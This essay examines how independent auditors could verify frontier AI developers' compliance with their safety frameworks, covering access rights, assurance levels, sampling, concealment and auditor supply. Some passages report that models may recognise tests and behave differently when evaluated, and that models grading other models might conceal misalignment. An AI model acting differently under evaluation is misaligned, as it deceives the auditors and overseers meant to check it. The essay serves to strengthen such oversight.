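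An auditor can also design a test for the developer's staff to run, watch them run it, and receive the full results. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released to the public. It wanted to know whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. Few outsiders had the infrastructure for such an experiment, so OpenAI ran it and had outside experts review the methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. But a company that runs a test also learns what is in it. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that stop developers from watching or influencing tests, so that developers can't prepare for the next one. An auditor who has to rely on company staff could at least withhold some questions until the day of the test.

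Secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a chip, could let auditors run evaluations without exposing either side's secrets. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of this by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. So far the method has worked only on small systems that are not in production.

Trade secrets are a more familiar problem. Companies considering a merger often let a "clean team" study confidential files in an isolated "clean room" and keep that team out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could set up a clean team to review an AI developer's files, which would matter most if the firm also worked for a rival. On-site review is slower and makes it harder to consult colleagues, but most compliance questions can be answered without taking files off-site.

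Auditors should divide the work when it involves hazardous information. A vetted biologist can read the model's answers that might help someone make a pathogen, while the lead auditor sees only the date, the score and the biologist's opinion. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material. The auditor can put dangerous details in a confidential annex for the board or a regulator and publish the conclusion without them.

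Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, is harder to accommodate. Showing a lawyer's memo to an auditor can waive the protection, and the company's opponents in a lawsuit could then demand the memo. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, such a memo might be the best evidence of when OpenAI adopted its reading of the rule. An auditor can often work around this by asking for the underlying facts, such as dates and logs, which privilege does not cover, and for a list of the withheld documents. If the list is long because managers copied lawyers on every safety decision, the auditor should say so in the report.

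### What the law would let an auditor demand

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a general right of access. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has one access clause for annual compliance audits and another for the adequacy assessments that licensed independent verification organizations would carry out at the largest developers.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment |
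|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer must provide** | All "materials" reasonably necessary | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other necessary information | The same |
| **Must access be timely?** | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| **Security restrictions the developer may impose** | Limits on taking notes, copying or removing materials; on-site review; confidentiality | The same | Reasonable, "narrowly tailored" restrictions |
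| **Must the report disclose limits on access?** | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, if material |
| **Who must keep the supporting evidence?** | Not stated | Not stated | The developer and the IVO, for at least five years |

The word "personnel" in the federal wording could matter. An Illinois developer could refuse interviews by arguing that an employee is not a "material." The auditor would have a good reply, because the required assessment of internal controls would be hard to do without talking to anyone, but the federal wording would avoid the argument.

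Restrictions on notes and copies are reasonable for model weights or details of a pathogen, but Illinois does not limit them to such material. An auditor who could keep nothing might be unable to defend a disputed finding a year later. To prevent this, the developer could store the evidence under seal on its premises, and the auditor could keep an index of it.

The federal clause for IVOs is stricter on developers, but it may not protect hazardous information. It allows restrictions that protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but doesn't mention cybersecurity, public safety or national security, all of which appear in the clause for compliance audits. Model weights are probably trade secrets anyway, but a list of ways to make a pathogen might not be, so Congress should add hazardous information to what the clause protects.

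The IVO's duty to disclose material limits on its access is the most useful of these provisions. If a developer withheld its internal access logs for March, an IVO would have to report that limitation explicitly. An Illinois auditor has to describe only the nature of the information reviewed, so an attentive reader might notice that March was missing. Officials could also demand the IVO's full report and supporting materials, and if they thought the public version hid too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redactions.

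Confidentiality terms can hide limits on what an auditor was allowed to see. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts for outside testers treat unreleased models and their outputs as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before a tester publishes. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Such review is understandable for a voluntary test, but a compliance auditor should have the right to disclose that the company withheld evidence, even when the evidence itself must stay secret.

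The FRONTIER Act's daily fines would apply to a developer that denied access. Illinois is less clear. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) mentions fines for failing to have the required audit but none specifically for obstructing the auditor. A court might decide that an audit without the necessary records does not meet the Illinois requirement. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement takes effect. That would also be a good time to settle the terms of access.

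Auditors don't need a court to respond when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Brundage and colleagues want them to draw an adverse inference, with a fair process for resolving disagreements. If Alder had refused to hand over its access logs, the auditor should not have accepted the signed approvals as proof that Alder kept its promise.

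## How much confidence can an audit give?

Two auditors can reach the same favorable conclusion about a developer even if one interviewed the safety officer for an afternoon and the other spent months reading logs. Accountants tell readers which kind of check they did by stating one of two levels of assurance, limited or reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits.

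### Limited and reasonable assurance

The accountants' definitions come from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for checks on things other than past financial statements, such as compliance with a regulation. Both definitions depend on the risk that the auditor will reach the wrong conclusion when the company's account is materially false. Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows a higher risk, but the auditor must still do enough work to give readers meaningfully more confidence than they had before.

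*Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, explains that the two kinds of report also use different wording. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that management's statement is reasonable. With limited assurance, the auditor writes only that nothing came to light to suggest the statement was materially wrong, which an auditor could honestly write after checking very little.

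At Alder, the imaginary developer, employees used a coding model nine days before the safety officer approved it. In a limited engagement, the auditor might ask the officer how approvals work and check that each of the year's four models has a signed approval. All four do, so the auditor could truthfully report finding no sign of a breach. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would normally test whether the approval process worked in practice, and would probably find the breach by comparing approval times with the access logs.

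Limited assurance is a broad category. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* compares the work behind reasonable assurance to a financial statement audit, but the work behind limited assurance can range from just above trivial to just below that level. The IAASB has auditors summarize what they did because a reader who sees only the words "limited assurance" knows little about how much work the auditor did.

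Light checks also work better on financial accounts than on newer subjects. ICAEW notes that an auditor can review half-year accounts mainly by asking questions and comparing figures, because the same auditor has usually audited the company before and double-entry bookkeeping has built-in checks. But a company's carbon footprint may be calculated in one employee's spreadsheet. Records of compliance with a safety framework are probably more like that spreadsheet, at least for the first few audits, so limited assurance about a framework is likely to be weaker than limited assurance about half-year accounts.

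Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB notes that when a wrong conclusion would have serious enough consequences, anything less than reasonable assurance may not be meaningful to readers. A promise to halt development of a dangerous model seems to qualify. The auditor doesn't have to provide reasonable assurance on every promise, since the standard allows one report to give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance.

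### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues call their grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how much readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Duration | Treatment of possible deception | Recommended for |
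|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** (limited) | One AI system, mainly by querying several versions of it; the company's written statements; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Takes the company's statements largely on trust | All frontier developers, as a minimum |
| **AAL-2** (moderate) | One or more systems and wider company practices; partial access to model internals; sample logs, decision records and staff interviews | Months, at least | Checks statements against direct evidence, but assumes no active deception | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
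| **AAL-3** (high) | Any system, process or decision; full access to all models | Several years | Looks for deception, but could miss a very sophisticated scheme | Early trials at leading developers |
| **AAL-4** (very high) | All of this plus computing hardware, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Assumes that a well-funded company may cheat whenever it can | Later trials; possibly international agreements |

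An AAL-1 auditor might conclude, in the negative wording of limited assurance, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but could easily miss a gap between a company's paperwork and its practice, such as Alder's. If the audit covered only Alder's public chatbot, the auditor might never learn of the coding model. Readers who applied a correct finding about the chatbot to the whole company would be making what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

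At AAL-2, the auditor might report a positive but narrow conclusion: it reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that staff followed the release rule for a particular model. Such an audit can expose carelessness or a company's habit of reporting only its most favorable test results. It would probably catch Alder's breach if the auditor examined the coding model, but it could still miss a secret training run.

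An AAL-3 auditor could conclude that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. An auditor needs this kind of conclusion to confirm that a company has paused training, because the company may not have disclosed every run. The remaining assumptions are that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

AAL-4 is for readers who think the company will cheat. Auditors would use tamper-evident logs and inspect the chips, destroying a few to look for hidden modifications. They could then rule out every plausible way the company might have evaded a restriction. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither government would take the other's word.

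They suggest, as an example, counting a company among "the most advanced" developers if it produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even several million dollars a year is small compared with the $1 billion that a company must have spent on AI before the FRONTIER Act would cover it, so cost is a weak reason for the biggest developers to stop at AAL-1.

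Other researchers already use the levels as shorthand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares them with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside testing. AEF-1 does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system, so a tester could meet it and still fall well short of AAL-2.

### Which levels are feasible now

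AAL-1 audits already exist. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, once developers had better ways to protect their secrets and auditors had more standard methods.

Since then, outsiders have gained deeper access, but only briefly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two reviews in which evaluators worked inside a company. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but could not query the model involved. Both reviews went deeper than AAL-1 in some respects but were much too short and narrow for AAL-2. A full AAL-2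 audit now looks achievable, particularly at Anthropic, which has started to give METR access similar to an employee's. Such an audit would need to combine that access with months of work across the company.

Of the higher levels, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, but thought they might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon. One obstacle is that an auditor would have to be confident of noticing if an employee switched off a safety feature for a few seconds or carried model weights out on a USB stick. Auditors also need monitoring that can catch such changes as they happen, without exposing the secrets it protects.

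Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, are a partial answer. In principle, a developer could prove how it trained a model while keeping the training data secret, but these proofs still take too much computing power to be practical for large models. Some simpler methods are available today, such as auditors who work permanently on the premises, as American regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants, and rewards for whistleblowers. These could support trials of AAL-3, though probably not AAL-4, because a resident auditor can still be fooled.

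### What a random sample can catch

Auditors rarely have time to read every record, so they check a sample. Suppose a developer makes thousands of routine decisions a year about who may access its model weights, and 5% of them break its framework. The chance that 59 randomly chosen decisions all comply is 0.95^59, or about 5%, so a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one breach.

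If *p* is the share of decisions that break the rule and *n* is the size of the sample, the chance of catching at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The sample size an auditor needs barely depends on the total number of decisions, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. Checking 59 records works about as well for 5,000 decisions as for 50,000, so common problems can be found by checking relatively few records. Rare problems require a much larger sample. If only 1% of decisions break the rule, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of including a violation, and the auditor needs 299 records to raise that chance to 95%.

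Finding no breaches in 59 records suggests only that the breach rate is probably below 5%. Among 4,000 decisions, that would still allow almost 200 breaches.

Sampling works badly when a few decisions matter a great deal. Suppose a company made 40 decisions in a year about releasing models or continuing to train them, and one was a decisive breach. A random sample of 10 would include it only 25% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 38 of the 40, and checking them all would take little more work. Alder had only four new models, so its auditor could examine every one. A larger company's auditor could examine every major decision and sample the routine ones.

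These figures assume that an auditor who sees a breach will recognize it. That is realistic for a missing signature, but less so for a badly designed biology test. If the auditor recognized only 60% of the breaches in the sample, the chance of catching at least one in the 59 records would fall from 95% to 83%. The chance of catching the single breach among 40 decisions would fall from 25% to 15%.

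### How far a clean report should change a reader's mind

A clean report is one that lists no material breach. It is more reassuring when a breach was unlikely to begin with and when the audit would usually have caught one. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 30 have committed a material breach, and the audit never results in a false finding against a compliant company.

| | Audit catches half of breaches | Audit catches 90% of breaches |
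|---|---|---|
| Companies caught | 15 | 27 |
| Companies in breach that get a clean report | 15 | 3 |
| Compliant companies that get a clean report | 70 | 70 |
| **Share of clean reports that are wrong** | **15 of 85, or 18%** | **3 of 73, or 4%** |

A reader who initially saw a 30% chance of a decisive breach should therefore lower that estimate to about 18% after a clean report from the weaker audit, or about 4% after one from the stronger audit. An audit that checked only 10 of the 40 major decisions would have a 25% chance of catching the breach, so a clean report would lower the estimate only to about 24%.

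How likely someone thought a breach was before the audit matters as much as the audit itself. Someone who thought a breach was 60% likely should still put it at 13% after a clean report from the audit that catches 90% of breaches. Someone who started at 5% should end at about 2.6% even after a clean report from the weaker audit. A clean report can therefore reasonably leave a company's critic more worried than its admirers were before the audit.

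Dropping the assumption that audits never falsely accuse a company changes little for clean reports. If the weaker audit wrongly accused one in ten compliant companies, 19% of its clean reports would be wrong instead of 18%. Its unfavorable reports would be much less reliable, since 7 of the 22 companies it accused would be compliant. That is a good reason to let companies correct a draft before the auditor publishes it.

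All these starting figures are invented, because nobody knows how often frontier developers materially breach their frameworks or has measured how many breaches an audit catches. The arithmetic still shows which assumptions a reader has to make before relying on a clean report.

### When the company controls the list

Random sampling reduces the risk that the auditor picks unrepresentative records by chance, but it doesn't help if someone removes records before the auditor draws the sample. Suppose Alder made 400 access decisions, 20 of which broke its rules, and an employee left those 20 off the list. Even an auditor who checked all 380 remaining decisions would find no breaches, although the true breach rate was 5%.

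Concealment also makes clean reports less reliable. If 10 of the 30 companies in breach hide their breaches completely, the audit that catches 90% of breaches would catch 18 of the other 20. The remaining 12 companies in breach would receive clean reports, along with the 70 compliant ones. About 15% of clean reports would then be wrong, instead of 4%. An auditor could do excellent work on the available records and still provide little more confidence than the audit that caught only half of breaches.

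The best defense is to build the list from records that the company did not prepare for the audit. Alder's auditor therefore started from the access logs, and a cloud provider's invoices would be even harder for a developer to alter. The auditor should also choose the sample only after the company has handed over a final list, so that nobody can alter the chosen records first. These steps make cheating harder, but the company may also control the logs, and addressing that takes something like AAL-3 or AAL-4.

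An AI model can create a similar problem without anyone at the company intending it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behavior, warns that a model capable of both deception and recognizing tests could seem harmless during an evaluation but behave differently in use. Even if the auditor chose the questions at random, the model could still change its behavior when it recognized a test.

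Some evidence suggests that models respond differently depending on who appears to be testing them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an August 2026 experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person. Newer ones don't, which makes the effect harder to spot. Auditors therefore can't assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in ordinary use, though a small average difference doesn't show that models are hiding anything dangerous.

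One response is to sample what models do in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to observe a model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling random interactions does not let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are right, because a sample of real use can show how often a known problem occurs, but it will show no catastrophic behavior from a model that has never had the chance to cause a catastrophe. Auditors therefore also need deliberate tests, despite the weaknesses of such tests. These limits do not affect a check on whether Alder approved a model before using it, because that check depends on who approved it and when.

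### How long a conclusion lasts

A finding about what a company did last year stays true, but readers usually want to know about the company now. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a model's behavior changes even though its weights do not. For example, engineers might loosen a filter, give the model access to a new tool or rewrite its standing instructions. Any of these changes might immediately invalidate an auditor's conclusion that the model could not help with a cyberattack.

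Suppose a company makes one significant change a month, and each has a 5% chance of making the auditor's conclusion false. The conclusion would have an 86% chance of still holding after three months and a 54% chance after a year. If the changes were weekly, the chance after a year would be 7%. The real risk varies between changes, but a yearly audit of a product that changes constantly can become unreliable long before the next audit is due.

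Some audit findings last longer than others. A finding about the safety officer's authority might reasonably remain valid for a year, but one about a model's abilities should expire when the company trains the model further or gives it powerful new tools. A finding that a company complied with one version of its framework also does not establish that it complied with the next.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which an audit's conclusions lapse after material changes. There is no agreed threshold for which changes are material, and if every small update suspended the certificate, readers would soon ignore the suspensions. Live certification also requires constant monitoring, which AAL-1 auditors do not have. These auditors could at least give each conclusion an expiry date and list the changes that would end it sooner.

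Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter, with extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Under the monthly assumption above, a conclusion would still have about an 86% chance of being true when the next quarterly report came out. They regard periodic reviews with follow-up after major events as only a temporary substitute. That seems right for the internal AI agents they focus on, whose permissions can change from day to day. Continuous assessment would add much less for matters that change more slowly, such as board oversight.

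### Do the levels claim too much precision?

The AAL numbers rank levels of assurance but do not measure reliability. An AAL-2 audit is not necessarily twice as reliable as an AAL-1 audit. AAL-3 audits do not yet exist, so nobody has tested how many breaches they catch. Accountants have avoided putting numbers on their own levels of assurance. The IAASB describes the level of assurance as "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification" and treats the assessment of risk as a matter of professional judgment.

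Each level also combines several factors that can vary separately, including access, duration and the auditor's independence. METR's review at Anthropic had unusually deep access but lasted only three weeks. It fits neither AAL-1, which would understate what its evaluator could see, nor AAL-2, which would overstate how much of the company it covered.

Brundage and colleagues present the levels as preliminary sketches and call for policy research to specify them more rigorously. They mainly argue that readers need to know which assumptions an auditor left untested. Many people believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors have a more modest aim. Readers would be prone to the same mistake with an AI audit that stated no level. If it were labeled AAL-1, an informed reader would know that the auditor had largely taken the company's word. The levels also help match the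 cost of an audit to the harm a wrong conclusion could do.

This is a good reason to have levels, but only as a ranking. An AAL-2 audit should give more confidence than an AAL-1 audit of the same question by equally skilled people. How much more is unknown, and a skilled team at AAL-1 may well find things that a poor team at AAL-2 misses. Auditors should therefore never convert a level into a percentage, and should state the untested assumptions alongside it.

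*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes rating each stage of an AI system's life on a four-level scale, from inadequate access to full compliance with best practice. The lowest rating for any stage becomes the overall rating, so thorough work in one area can't hide a gap in another. The drawback is that a single rating covers both how much the auditor saw and how well the company did. Brundage and colleagues keep these separate, which is clearer, but they could adopt the lowest-rating rule. An auditor who spent months on release decisions and one afternoon on security should not claim AAL-2 for both.

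Researchers could also start measuring how reliable audits are. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and having a separate team repeat some audits. Agreement would be encouraging, but two teams can miss the same breach. A more direct test would be to plant harmless fake breaches in a company's records, with the board's permission, and count how many the auditors find.

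Suppose the auditors found 18 of 20 planted breaches. The best estimate of their catch rate would be 90%, but with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If a reader initially saw a 30% chance that the company had committed a material breach, a clean report would lower that to somewhere between less than 1% and about 12%. Real breaches may also be harder to find than planted ones, especially when someone is hiding them, so the remaining chance could exceed 12%.

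## Who could do the auditing?

An accounting firm could have done the whole audit of Alder's approval rule, because the work consisted of comparing dates and interviewing staff. But the firm would struggle to judge whether Alder's biology test could reveal that a model is dangerous. A group that tests models professionally could judge the test, but it might never have drawn an audit sample or kept evidence in a form that another auditor could check.

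The ratings in this table are rough judgments, since nobody has compared these candidates on the same frontier developer.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Audit discipline | Independence | Security clearance | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large accounting firms** | Low on frontier models | High | Strict formal rules, but often other business with developers | Some staff, mostly in government work | High |
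| **Accredited cybersecurity assessors** | High on security, low on other dangers | High | Formal rules | Some staff | Medium |
| **Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research** | High | Low to medium | Many personal and research ties to developers | Few staff | Low |
| **Algorithm-audit firms, which check products such as hiring software for bias** | Medium | Medium, with few agreed standards | Fewer ties to frontier developers | Few staff | Low |
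| **Universities** | High in some departments | Low | Varies with research funding | Few staff | Low, because academics have other jobs |
| **Combined teams** | High | High | Only as good as the most conflicted member | Cleared members can take the classified work | Limited by the scarcest specialists |

Clearance matters least for a compliance audit. Alder's logs are confidential but not classified, so the auditor could read them without any government's permission. Clearance matters more when the evidence includes state secrets, such as a government's own tests of what a model could do to military networks. A defense contractor would be an obvious choice to review that evidence. One such contractor, Booz Allen, already evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

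### Knowing the models or knowing how to audit

People mostly learn how frontier models work by building them or working closely with people who do, so few experts lack ties to a developer. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for this reason. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. METR responds that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. It does use model access and tokens (units of model use) that developers have provided.

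The answer about timing is good for that investigation, but it would not settle whether the same person should investigate OpenAI again. The simplest solution would be to send a colleague. A large firm can do that easily, but a small one may have no one else with the right skills. Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would be impractical, and they put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts.

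Research partnerships create a subtler conflict of interest. Before starting its current work at OpenAI, Apollo helped the company stress-test training methods meant to stop models from scheming. It therefore knows those methods unusually well, but may now be judging something it helped improve.

Accountants have long practice in documenting evidence and checking one another's work, but there is less evidence that they understand frontier models. CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, argued in a 2025 paper with the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) that the profession was uniquely placed to provide AI assurance (announced in *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, 2025). Both bodies represent people who would sell the service. KPMG (2026) announced that one of its own AI tools had undergone more than 900 technical tests and earned a certificate, but this doesn't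 show whether KPMG could test OpenAI's software.

Large firms may also have commercial ties to developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators embedded in a developer from having other significant business with it. An accounting firm that earned large consulting fees from OpenAI would fail that condition.

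### The accountants' joint offering

One attempt to combine the two kinds of expertise is already on sale. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. It pairs two checks:

- In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality.
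- AIUC-1 is a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Certification includes technical tests, which the assessors repeat every quarter.

Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI agents to audit firms, says the testing for its own AIUC-1 certificate used thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

The quarterly retesting is a clear improvement on an annual certificate, since agents change so quickly. But the offering is designed for businesses deciding whether to trust an AI agent. It does not cover whether OpenAI halted training when its framework required it to, or whether Anthropic's leadership saw a worrying result before a release. A developer could pass both the accountant's examination and the technical test while breaking its safety framework. The offering is more useful as a template, because it combines the two in one engagement, though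 someone would still have to write the equivalent of AIUC-1 for frontier developers.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The specialists have made more progress at the frontier developers. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators desks, company laptops and ongoing access comparable to that of internal risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-level access the same day. Anthropic has since begun giving METR this access.

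OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
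- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behavior such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internals of models, will help monitor and debug training.

None of the four assignments is a compliance audit, though the first three could produce evidence for one. Goodfire's work is the furthest from an audit because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it looks like contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presents the program as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. If the program does fulfill them, OpenAI may satisfy the accord without anyone checking whether it followed its framework.

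The program is also narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers thought the program fell far short. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, perhaps enough to prevent a firm conclusion. So hiring the right people does not guarantee a useful assessment.

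Still, OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily, and the terms give Transluce some protection. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. The two organizations also intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can use only employees whom OpenAI has approved, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, but this term would be awkward in an audit required by law, because a developer could use it to keep out a harsh critic. A government agency could do the vetting instead, so that the developer had no veto over its auditors.

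### Too few people for the work

Demand for auditors is growing quickly. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Each of the accord's six signatories is due to hire an auditor by the end of December.

Apollo's project took six people four months, or two person-years, to cover one subject at one company. If a thorough audit covered five subjects of that size, such as security, biology, cybersecurity, alignment and governance, auditing all six signatories would take about 60 person-years every year. A large accounting firm could easily find 60 people, but few of them could do Apollo's job. Specialist organizations have the skills but too few people. METR sent only one person to Anthropic for its March review.

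More permanent arrangements would need still more staff. Charnock and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. They also warn that evaluation organizations may have to move people from research and pre-release testing into developers' offices. Rules that protect independence make staffing even harder, because evaluators who rotate between companies need replacements and a ban on joining a developer afterward makes the job less attractive.

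Auditors already struggle to keep pace with the models. METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on May 8. Anthropic's policy requires a new report every three to six months, so the next could have been due within weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a deeper exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR tentatively planned the next one for late 2026. Before that next exercise, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity, the company's highest danger threshold, although METR did evaluate another OpenAI model in June.

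Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role that nobody on their team understands. His argument is persuasive for an adequacy assessment, where an auditor has to notice that an expert made a bad choice, but his standard is too strict for most compliance questions. An auditor doesn't need to know how to train Astra to check whether a training run continued after August 7, although someone on the team has to be able to read the computing records.

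The shortage is therefore mainly of people who can judge the science. If auditors with ordinary training handled approvals, deadlines and access logs, the scientists could spend their time on questions that only they can answer.

### A research institute for auditors

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, along with the paper that proposed the AI Assurance Levels. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank and writes that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". It plans to run a few pilot audits, but mostly wants to develop standards, tools and policies that others can use.

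BenchRisk, a tool from AVERI's Sean McGregor and colleagues, assesses how reliable a benchmark is. An auditor could apply it to a developer's private tests and vouch for their quality without publishing them. This would help with outdated tests, and auditors could use the same tool at every developer.

AVERI is small, and its launch announcement named seven staff, including Brundage. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and was seeking $13 million to cover a staff of 14. Its funders are Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, AIUC, the investor Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, and several current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them current executives. No donor provides a majority of its funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google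 DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered credits for using their models.

These ties matter for AVERI's work on standards because AIUC sells AI certification and insurance and could profit if audits became universal. They would be more troubling if AVERI issued verdicts on developers. Because AVERI publishes its list, readers can at least take the ties into account.

### Ways to widen the supply

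Either accountants could be trained in AI or AI experts could be trained in auditing. KPMG offers accountants a webcast on how AI affects SOC examinations, worth one credit of professional education. It may help them recognize when AI matters to an audit, but it won't teach them to design a test for biological risk. Training AI experts in auditing looks quicker, since audit methods such as sampling and record-keeping change much less from year to year than AI does. But finding enough of these experts is difficult because developers want to hire them too. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, though base pay does not include the stock that a developer can offer.

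Accreditation would help customers identify competent firms and might persuade more firms to invest in the field. But it takes time. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm, the American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, in September 2024, and Sensiba received its own in May 2025. An accreditor also needs a standard to test against, and no standard for frontier audits is detailed enough yet. Strict requirements based on ISO 42001 could exclude METR while admitting firms that have never examined a frontier model. Governments could face the same problem if they licensed auditors.

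Subcontracting is easier to start. An accounting firm could check the records, hire a specialist evaluator for the science and a security assessor for the model weights, and sign the report. This resembles the combined teams that Homewood and colleagues suggest. But subcontracting doesn't increase the number of biologists, and several accounting firms might hire the same one. The lead firm also has to understand the specialists' work well enough to rely on it, or its signature adds little. If the specialists disagree with the lead firm or with one another, the lead firm should say so in the report. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to allow this.

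Developers employ many experts, and Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested having American and Chinese labs review each other's models. This would supply skilled reviewers immediately, but it seems a poor basis for an audit because they would see a rival's valuable secrets and have a reason to find fault.

AI could reduce the labor each audit needs. It suits repetitive work with a clear answer, such as matching thousands of deployments to their approvals. It is less dependable at interpreting what models did and why. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had so much evidence that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. Using OpenAI's model to look for faults in OpenAI would also create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues relay a concern that models grading other models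 might help conceal misalignment, which would be worse in an audit. Using a different developer's model would reduce that risk, but the two models might miss the same problems.

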